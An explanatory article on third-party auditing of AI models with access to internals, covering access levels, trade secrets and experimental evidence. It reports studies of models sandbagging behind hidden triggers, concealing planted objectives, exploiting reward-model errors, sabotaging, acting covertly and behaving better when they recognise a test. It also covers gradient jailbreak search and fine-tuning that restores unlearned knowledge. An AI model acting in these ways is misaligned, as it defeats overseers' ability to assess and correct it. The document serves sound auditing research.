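# Third-party auditing of AI systems with access to model internals: trade secrets, confidentiality and researcher access rights

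## What is third-party auditing with access to model internals?

In third-party auditing of AI systems, people who are neither a model's developer nor its customers examine the model or the company that built it. Most of these auditors send the model questions and read its answers. Auditors with access to model internals can also examine the calculations that produce those answers, and often the developer's records of how it built and tested the model.

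A 2025 test shows why auditors ask for access to model internals. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed low rates of deception, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports Apollo's concern that evaluation awareness might explain the result. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested. More questions of the same kind would not settle the matter, since a model that recognises one test may well recognise the next. Better evidence would have to come from the developer, which can inspect what happens inside the model as it answers and holds earlier versions of the model, its training data and transcripts of internal tests. The developer has to decide how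 much of this to share, since each item would help the auditors but most would also be useful to competitors.

### What there is to see inside a model

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation that uses many billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its input with its own weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

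At the end of the stack the network produces one raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next. A formula called softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. An ordinary user sees only the token drawn. Suppose a model would begin its reply to a dangerous request with the word "Sure" once in 2,000 tries. An auditor who can only send queries needs about 2,000 attempts to see this happen once, whereas an auditor who can see the logits can calculate the probability, 0.0005, from a single run.

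Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wanted, and the gradient gives, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient and repeats this many times. The same mathematics works on the input, so an auditor with access to gradients can calculate, rather than guess, which change to a prompt would most raise the chance of a forbidden answer. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. They also fine-tune models, which means training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. An auditor can use fine-tuning to remove those refusals and see what the model is still able to do.

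Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is text, so strictly speaking it is an output and not part of the model's internals. But companies often hide it from ordinary users, so auditors have to request access to it, as they do for the internals.

### Audits, evaluations and third parties

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an audit as a structured evaluation of how well a model and its developer's methods meet specific requirements, done to find risks and make the system more transparent. An evaluation on its own can be just a measurement, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes. It becomes part of an audit when someone uses the result to answer a stated question or compares it with a stated criterion.

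A third-party auditor is not necessarily independent, since it may still depend on the company for money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds the condition that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, relies on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access from them.

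METR is probably the best-known outside evaluator of such models. In May 2024 Beth Barnes, then its head of research, published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to correct a belief that METR had audited GPT-4 and Claude. Barnes described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements and was neither entitled nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect release decisions. METR's access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that the company released.

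By 2026 access had improved a good deal, but a different objection to the word "audit" had appeared. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that talk of "auditing" and "verifying" is premature. Cotra argues that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. If an audit needs criteria, then on this view much of what is called auditing is not yet auditing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which developers would state their safety claims and evaluators would try to verify or falsify each one. Evaluators would then have claims to check, but they would still lack settled methods for checking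 them.

### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues classify access by what it lets an auditor do. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. This is enough for manual attacks, where a person tries different prompts to get the model to break its rules. Grey-box access adds some internal information. If that includes next-token probabilities, an attack program can vary a prompt and keep whichever wording makes a forbidden answer more likely, even while the model still refuses. With white-box access, the auditor has full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, and can fine-tune it. This allows latent-space attacks, in which the auditor alters the activations directly instead of searching for a prompt that would have the same effect.

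De facto white-box access lets an auditor run any analysis on a model indirectly, without being able to copy its weights. The auditor can still do mechanistic interpretability, which means tracing which internal parts of the network produce a behaviour. In the paper's comparison of techniques, the only thing white-box access adds is the ability to copy the weights, which is not itself a test.

Outside-the-box access is a separate category, not a level on the same scale. It covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results, so an auditor can check whether the training data contains the questions used in a later test. Full access to the weights does not allow this check, because the weights do not include a list of the training texts. However, an auditor who has every document but no access to the model cannot run tests on it.

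The difference matters for the question that Apollo was asking about Claude. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. It then lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
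- Strong tests and attacks suggest that the model has no propensity to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
- Monitoring would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Querying the model would let an outsider begin to check only the claim about tests and attacks. An auditor needs the training records to check what training rewarded and the company's logs to check internal use. Checking the claim about monitoring requires the raw chain of thought and some knowledge of the monitoring system. An auditor with only the complete weights could still say little about two or three of the four claims.

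Casper and colleagues conclude that audit results are hard to interpret unless the auditor says what access it had. Their scheme leaves out time, which Apollo was short of in 2025. Charnock and colleagues therefore describe access along three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for the evaluation. They combine these into three levels, AL1 to AL3, and each level includes everything in the one before.

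| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box queries; raw chain of thought; checkpoints; a version without safety training; a switch to turn safety filters off | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, control over sampling and the filters' responses | Adds activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function and full access to the filters |
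| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training data; system prompt; safety measures and their performance; assertions about internal tests | Adds tool configurations, sampling settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | Adds the make-up of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds and safety datasets |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
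| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The levels are meant to make the EU's Code of Practice more specific. Providers of general-purpose models can use this voluntary 2025 code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, providers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the term is not defined. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's term "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes. This reading is unofficial, and they concede that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that they worked only from what companies and evaluators had made public. Apollo's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 took less than a week, which on their reading is well short of the time needed for even the lowest level.

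The two papers use the terms slightly differently. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access. The term "grey-box" alone therefore doesn't establish whether an auditor could retrain the model, which is an important difference in access.

Generous access on one dimension only partly makes up for limited access on another. Log-probabilities let an evaluator reach a statistically firm result from fewer samples, which saves time. But many internal reports are of little use to a team that has only three days to read them. And some faults, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), remain very hard to find by querying the model, even for someone who has the full dataset and specification.

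### From short tests to work inside the companies

Outside testing of the leading models began on a small scale. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests on early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its first evaluation, of GPT-4 and Claude, in March 2023 and its next in August 2024. As of January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary audit of a leading proprietary model that had gone beyond black-box access and limited documentation, such as the short summaries called model cards. Testing then became more regular and somewhat deeper. For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, and around that time some evaluators began to see chains of thought. Evaluators could still receive little information about the company's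 own tests. In one case, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the internal results.

In 2026 audits widened from the models to the companies that develop them. Between February and March, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. In September Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's controls as on its model. That month, leading companies promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving METR such access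 in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

### Why developers hold back

Auditors need information whose value to the company depends on secrecy. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. Details of how a company selects its training data would save a rival much trial and error. Even modest access can reveal sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have used log-probabilities to work out facts about a model's size and architecture. Trade-secret law protects information only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company has to be careful about whom it tells and on what terms.

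Anthropic says it keeps some safety-related information from the public because it could help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, as with details of compute and training. Readers of a redacted report may have no way to tell whether a passage was removed to protect everyone or mainly to protect the company. Evaluators also have information to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that a test loses its value if the developer sees the questions in advance, so an evaluator may be unwilling to run its best tests on the developer's machines.

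An independent party can review the sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, as Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* proposes. The public must then trust the reviewer instead of the company, which is an improvement if the reviewer is competent and independent, but the public still cannot see the evidence. This problem came before the British Parliament in late 2026. METR had used internal data to estimate how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and found that the company's models were likely improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Anthropic had passages of the report removed, and a House of Commons committee asked on what basis. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers, and that the committee could not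 have it either. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

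## What does internal access reveal that queries miss?

Deeper access puts some of a developer's secrets at risk, so auditors need to show that it lets them find faults they would otherwise miss. Casper and colleagues make the fullest case that it does. They give several separate arguments, some of which have held up better than others in later experiments.

### Too many inputs to try

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible 20-token prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that such strings far outnumber the particles in the known universe. Testers can therefore never try them all, so the worst behaviour they find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

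This is correct, but only for worst cases. An auditor can estimate how often a fault occurs in ordinary use from a random sample of conversations. If 3,000 sampled conversations contain no fault, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000, however many prompts are possible. The estimate holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones and the model treats both alike. It is also little help in predicting whether a user who deliberately searches for a rare prompt that triggers the fault will find one.

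White-box access helps only if it lets the auditor search the space of prompts better or avoid searching it, because access does not make that space smaller.

### Searching with gradients

Gradients offer a better way to search for inputs that make a model fail. They work very well on image-recognition systems, because an image consists of numbers that an attack program can nudge in whichever direction does the most damage. Text is harder because there is no token halfway between two words. Programs get around this by using the gradient to pick promising token substitutions, then testing them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a human tester would be very unlikely to think of them.

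Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods for attacking language models are competitive, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective. They add that several of the best attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running a gradient search on an open model and then trying the result on the closed one. They take this as a sign that many black-box attacks are indirect white-box attacks. It also means an auditor can get part of the benefit of gradients without the developer's cooperation.

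### Fine-tuning and tampering

The argument from fine-tuning has better experimental support. Developers try to remove dangerous abilities from their models, and an auditor wants to know whether an ability is gone or merely suppressed. Che and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and applied eight "unlearning" methods intended to remove biological knowledge that someone could misuse. Several saved versions from each method, plus one model that was already public, gave them 65 models. They then tried eleven ways to bring the knowledge back, five through the prompt and six by changing the model's activations or weights.

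The original model answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice biology test correctly. The scores for five of the unlearning methods were:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| PullBack and proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
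| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting left most of the knowledge in the model, but an auditor limited to prompts would have concluded that it had removed nearly all of it. Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients, so a better search for prompts did not close this gap. Only the last method in the table resisted tampering, and it impaired the model's fluency.

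The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. That is very little training from which to learn a field, so it seems much more likely that the auditor is measuring knowledge the model had kept than knowledge that fine-tuning taught it again.

The results matter most for models whose weights are public or might leak, or which customers can fine-tune. They are less obviously relevant to closed models that outsiders can only query, but Che and colleagues argue that tampering gives a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve, including prompts that nobody has invented yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The pattern held for 60 of the 65 when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests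 AI models, supplied an attack it had kept secret from the rest of the team.

This rule of thumb is useful but has exceptions. The estimate can also be far too cautious. A developer could fairly object to a score of 66% when the best known prompt reaches only 28%. Every model in the study derives from one small model, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Checking an explanation against the computation

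A model asked to explain its answer will produce a plausible explanation, but the explanation is often a poor guide to how the model reached the answer. An auditor who can see the model's activations can check whether the explanation is accurate. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. Queries only let the auditor compare answers on the topics they thought to ask about, while access to activations also lets them test whether those activations represent the user's politics at all.

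The usual tool is an activation probe, a small classifier that works on activations instead of text. The auditor runs the model on two sets of prompts that differ in one respect and records the activations h at a chosen layer. The simplest probe is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h, conservative users) − mean(h, liberal users)

The auditor classifies a new conversation by calculating v · h, which measures how far the conversation's activations, h, point in the direction v. A high score suggests a conservative user. If no probe can separate the two groups, the model is probably not treating them differently. The probes' failure is stronger evidence of this than a collection of balanced answers, but it is not proof, because the information may be present in a form too complicated for the probes to detect. A successful probe does not prove sycophancy either, since a model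 can hold information without using it.

Steering tests whether the model uses it. While the model is running, the auditor adds a multiple of v to its activations:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards one group and a negative α towards the other. If the answers change, the direction v has some influence on them. The main danger is that the push creates a fault instead of revealing one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that steering models towards honesty often made them falsely confess to misbehaviour, so the auditor followed false leads.

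### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness undermines the strongest defence of black-box testing, which is that a good random sample shows how a model behaves in ordinary use. How much a passed test counts in favour of safety depends on a ratio:

P(pass | safe model) / P(pass | unsafe model)

Suppose a safe model always passes a test and an unsafe one passes one time in ten. A pass is then ten times as likely from a safe model, so it is good evidence of safety. But if the unsafe model recognises the test and behaves well during it, it also passes almost every time, and the auditor learns almost nothing from a pass.

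Experimental evidence indicates that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the o3 model's chain of thought and measured how often it then acted covertly. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outsider with ordinary query access could not have run this experiment, which required permission to edit the model's reasoning but not a copy of the weights.

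Models can also recognise a test without saying so in their chain of thought. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that translates activations into words, and found unspoken awareness of being tested in 6.5% of cases, against 0.8% where the model mentioned it. When Anthropic steered Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress their internal representation of being tested, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should have access to activations, the right to fine-tune, and the same steering tools as a company's own staff.

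The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap between what models recognise and what they mention. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) summarises the institute's figures for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards whether a conversation had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate at which the models raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who read only the chain of thought would have concluded that awareness was declining. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

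Apollo Research says evaluators must assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness always affects black-box results materially. This assumption is a reasonable precaution, but the evidence does not show that it is true. Donnelly and colleagues mention research on open-weight reasoning models in which inserting or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers. Apollo Research also tests models for a living, so it has an interest in wider access, though this does not make its figures wrong.

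A more serious difficulty is that internal tools may not reliably detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. This is hard to check because nobody normally knows whether a model took a given prompt to be a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then checked whether tools that read the model's activations could predict the symbol before it appeared.

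Each tool's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen aware case above a randomly chosen unaware one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four sets of prompts, the best probe had a median score of 0.66, and the best of the other tools had 0.72. Four probes built from contrasting prompts, one of them taken from Anthropic's own work, scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Anthropic's 6.5% figure for Mythos Preview came partly from probes of this general type, so it is better treated as a rough estimate than as a count.

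The study covers only one model, and the researchers built their detectors on the original version before applying them to the retrained one, which may have put the detectors at a disadvantage. One result also favours plain queries. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the conversation was not an evaluation cut the symbol's rate to below 1% on every set of prompts they tried it on, while steering had a weaker effect on most of them. Auditors can easily try this, though it might not work on a model that is more likely to treat such statements as false.

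### The auditing game of Marks and colleagues

Researchers can test whether an audit would catch a hidden fault by planting one and asking others to look for it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The objective they planted concerns reward models, which developers often use in training to score a language model's answers as a substitute for human judgement. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of being helpful.

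The organisers invented 52 such mistakes, for example favouring chocolate in recipes where it does not belong. They trained a model on made-up documents describing the mistakes, then trained it to exploit them, and finally trained it not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the organisers had trained it to do. Between them, they used conversation, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Three of the four found the hidden objective.

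The result supports deeper access, but model internals contributed less to it than one might expect. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team that failed was the one without them. Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings solved it 42% of the time. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to winning.

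The game proves that auditors can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal. With only four teams, it cannot show how often they would. It also cannot separate the value of access from the skill of the team that happened to lack it. And the planted flaw differed from a real one in ways that pull in opposite directions:

- The training data contained documents describing the flaw. A flaw that arose by accident would leave no such description for a search to find, so the game was probably too easy for teams with the data.
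- The mistakes were fictional. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes, outside reviewers could not detect the cheating from the model's answers alone, so the game may have been too hard for anyone limited to queries.
- Every team was investigating a model that really did have a hidden objective. Nobody had to clear an innocent model, and the game therefore says nothing about false alarms.

Results also depend on how well the model conceals the flaw. In the original game, one black-box trick was to have the model continue a text about an assistant instead of replying as one, which produced revealing statements in 11.4% of samples. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and found that the same trick almost never worked. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations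 down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. One feature became active when the model was exploiting the planted mistakes. However, they did not run the game with human teams and are unsure whether the feature would have led anyone to the answer.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A human working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two innocent models. This is reassuring about overt saboteurs, but people worry most about models that conceal what they are doing.

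### Where queries did as well or better

While lobbying over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as auditing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote the statement, call it unsubstantiated.

Google's argument holds for source code in the literal sense. A neural network's source code defines its layers and training procedure, but what the model has learned is in its weights, so reading the code will not show whether it has learned how to make a pathogen. The argument does not apply to weights, activations or fine-tuning. In the unlearning experiments, for example, testing inputs and outputs gave the wrong answer, and tampering with the model gave a better one.

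However, AuditBench gives some support to the general idea behind Google's claim. Sheshadri, Ewart and their colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for one country's interests. They trained the models not to confess, then had an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, audit them with different tools. The agent could make ten guesses in each run and succeeded if any of them was right.

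The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool was a black-box one that raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The next two best tools were also black-box and used a helper model. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on the models with the most thorough training against confession.

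The white-box tools did worse partly because the agent often failed to use the relevant evidence they produced. On models that cheated by writing the expected test answers into their code, the sparse autoencoder picked out features about the format of programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have done better. The planted behaviours may also differ from those that emerge in ordinary training. And the winning black-box tools need more than a chat window, since a company would have to let auditors bypass the chat format or write the beginning of the model's reply. Even so, this evidence suggests that an auditor who had to choose would do better with flexible queries than with access to activations.

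### An audit that failed despite internal access

The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game about sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models. Two performed below their ability unless a hidden trigger was present. The other three were honest, but the team gave two of them harmless oddities, such as switching languages mid-thought, to mislead the auditors. The auditing team had the weights of all five models and had to say which were sandbagging.

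In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could use conversation, transcripts and probes, but could not train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, which was worse than guessing. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models, and the only model they judged fit for release was in fact sandbagging.

White-box methods were not mainly to blame for the failure, since the auditors had relied chiefly on transcripts and prompts. Their deception probes had pointed to one of the sandbagging models, and would have led to somewhat better predictions overall. But the probes also reacted to the harmless oddities, and the auditors had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones. They therefore gave the probes little weight, and access to activations was of limited use to them.

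In the second phase the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test restored its full performance on that test. This let them catch the sandbagging model they had previously declared safe, and clear one of the honest models. But they also became less suspicious of the other sandbagging model, which they had rightly flagged before, and finished with two of the five models judged correctly.

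Fine-tuning was still the best method anyone tried, but it is better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a higher score does not prove that a model was hiding something. Taylor and colleagues caution that their results come from one auditing team and from flaws trained in on purpose, which may be harder to detect than accidental ones. They also found afterwards that the auditors could probably have caught the second sandbagging model and cleared another honest one with the same technique, but had run out of time to try it on either.

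## How much access does an audit need?

The auditors in the sandbagging game had the weights of all five models but ran out of time. Access is only one of the resources an audit needs. An auditor with little access can sometimes compensate by sending more queries or analysing the answers more thoroughly, and a company may agree to that more readily than to opening up its model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure these trade-offs. They varied an auditor's access, number of queries and computing power together, and recorded how well simulated audits did with each combination.

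### Measuring what access is worth

The researchers first choose an audit question whose answer they already know, such as whether a particular reply was a lie, and a measure of how well an audit answers it. They then train a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor, to answer the question from whatever the auditor could see. Unlike an activation probe, this probe can also work from text or probabilities alone.

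The researchers next set up a grid of three resources: the level of access, the number of queries and the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the probe. Access grows in steps, from the model's answer to the logits or log-probabilities behind it, and then to the activations of its hidden layers (the layers between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. For each combination r, the researchers train probes of several designs and keep the best score, P(r). They then draw curves through the combinations that score equally well, like contour lines on a map. If one curve joins "little access, many queries" to "much access, few queries", an auditor can trade access for queries or the reverse. If extra access leaves the score unchanged, it does not help with that question.

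P(r) is a lower bound, since a better probe might do more with the same resources. The method also requires full access and a set of known answers. It can therefore inform rules about audits, but an auditor could not run it on a model whose developer withholds access.

Goyal and colleagues use two measures of quality. When the answer is a number, they use the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimate and truth over N cases:

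MAE = (1/N) Σ_i |estimate_i − truth_i|

For yes-or-no questions, they use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When lies are rare, a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. For example, if one reply in 100 is a lie, and a probe catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, about 85% of its flags will be false.

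### Fairness: more queries beat more access

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with characteristics x, and A is the person's group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with a wide range of gaps on artificial data, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, but more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

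This is to be expected, because the gap is a difference between the groups' average outputs. An auditor who splits n queries evenly between the groups and compares the averages has a standard error of at most 1/√n, which is 0.10 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000. Goyal and colleagues obtained their "true" gaps in much the same way, by comparing each classifier's predictions on 10,000 fresh inputs. An auditor measuring this gap should ask for a generous query limit before asking for activations.

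New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, doubt that such an audit needs more than black-box access, provided the auditor knows what a realistic pool of applicants looks like.

### Manipulated answers

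All of this assumes that the company reports the model's real answers. In Goyal and colleagues' second task, a dishonest developer receives a query x but returns the model's response to a different input, chosen because it is close to x and gets the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. The auditor has to tell real responses from substituted ones across 1,500 small classifiers.

With only the yes-or-no prediction, AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Either answer is plausible, and an auditor who didn't already know the model couldn't tell which was real. Averaged over the other resources, AUROC rose by 0.08 with access to the logit and by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it retains information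 about the input that later layers have lost. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data improved AUROC little, and larger probes rarely helped.

These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, though the average includes audits with a single query per model, which stayed near chance. The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When the developer chose the nearest input with the opposite prediction, that input tended to lie close to the model's decision boundary. Its logit was therefore near zero, and access to logits was enough for near-perfect detection. A more determined developer might forge the activations too. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many consistent layers is harder than flipping one answer, which is plausible, but they did not simulate a developer who tried it.

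### Lies told by language models

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asks whether a statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model, when told to deceive, gives a wrong answer about something it otherwise gets right. The probe has access to the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

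When Goyal and colleagues gave the probe access to the hidden layer nearest the output, its AUROC rose by 0.13 on average. Each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. If this pattern held generally, a company could give auditors most of the benefit by sharing one layer's activations.

More data partly made up for not having access to hidden layers. Increasing the number of labelled transcripts from 100 to 3,000 raised the score by about 0.17 without hidden layers and by about 0.06 with them. But the score with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers was 0.90, still slightly below the 0.92 reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. The 0.90 also depends on log-probabilities, which many companies do not provide. With the reply text alone, the score was 0.86.

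The exchange rate varied a lot between models:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text and log-probabilities | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer added |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 |

On Mistral, the extra data helped more than access to the layer, and on Gemma the two helped equally. Most of the average advantage of access comes from Qwen. Goyal and colleagues rightly warn that an access requirement calibrated on one model may be wrong for another.

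More seriously, the same probes performed much worse on kinds of lie absent from the training examples. In one, a user announces a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer. In another, the model picks a wrong option in a multiple-choice test under similar pressure. In the third, it misdescribes its own character. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie and 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones.

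More access sometimes lowered scores. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's score fell from 0.57 with log-probabilities to 0.49 with every layer, and Mistral's fell from 0.56 to 0.47, so the probes with the most access did no better than chance. But on false denials of knowledge, full access raised Qwen's score from 0.63 to 0.87. When the probe had access to hidden layers, adding more transcripts of the original kind of lie slightly lowered the average score on new kinds.

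The score probably fell because the probes had learned something narrower than lying. The researchers ran each transcript through the model with its system prompt included to record the activations, so these could carry traces of the instruction to deceive even though the probes never saw it. On Llama, the score fell least for lies about the model's character, where the system prompt may also tell the model to lie. If a model deceived people on its own initiative, an auditor would have no such traces to find. Auditors may therefore find it harder to get examples of the right kind of lie than to get access, but this experiment did not vary how many kinds of lie the probes learned from.

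### How far the exchange rates can be trusted

The three tasks support the general claim that the value of access depends on the question, but they are a poor guide to exactly how much access an audit needs. The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs each, the language models were all open and answered benchmark questions, and the scores depend on the probes Goyal and colleagues chose to build. Their scale of access also stops at activations, so it leaves out fine-tuning and training data, which were probably the most useful kinds of access in the auditing games.

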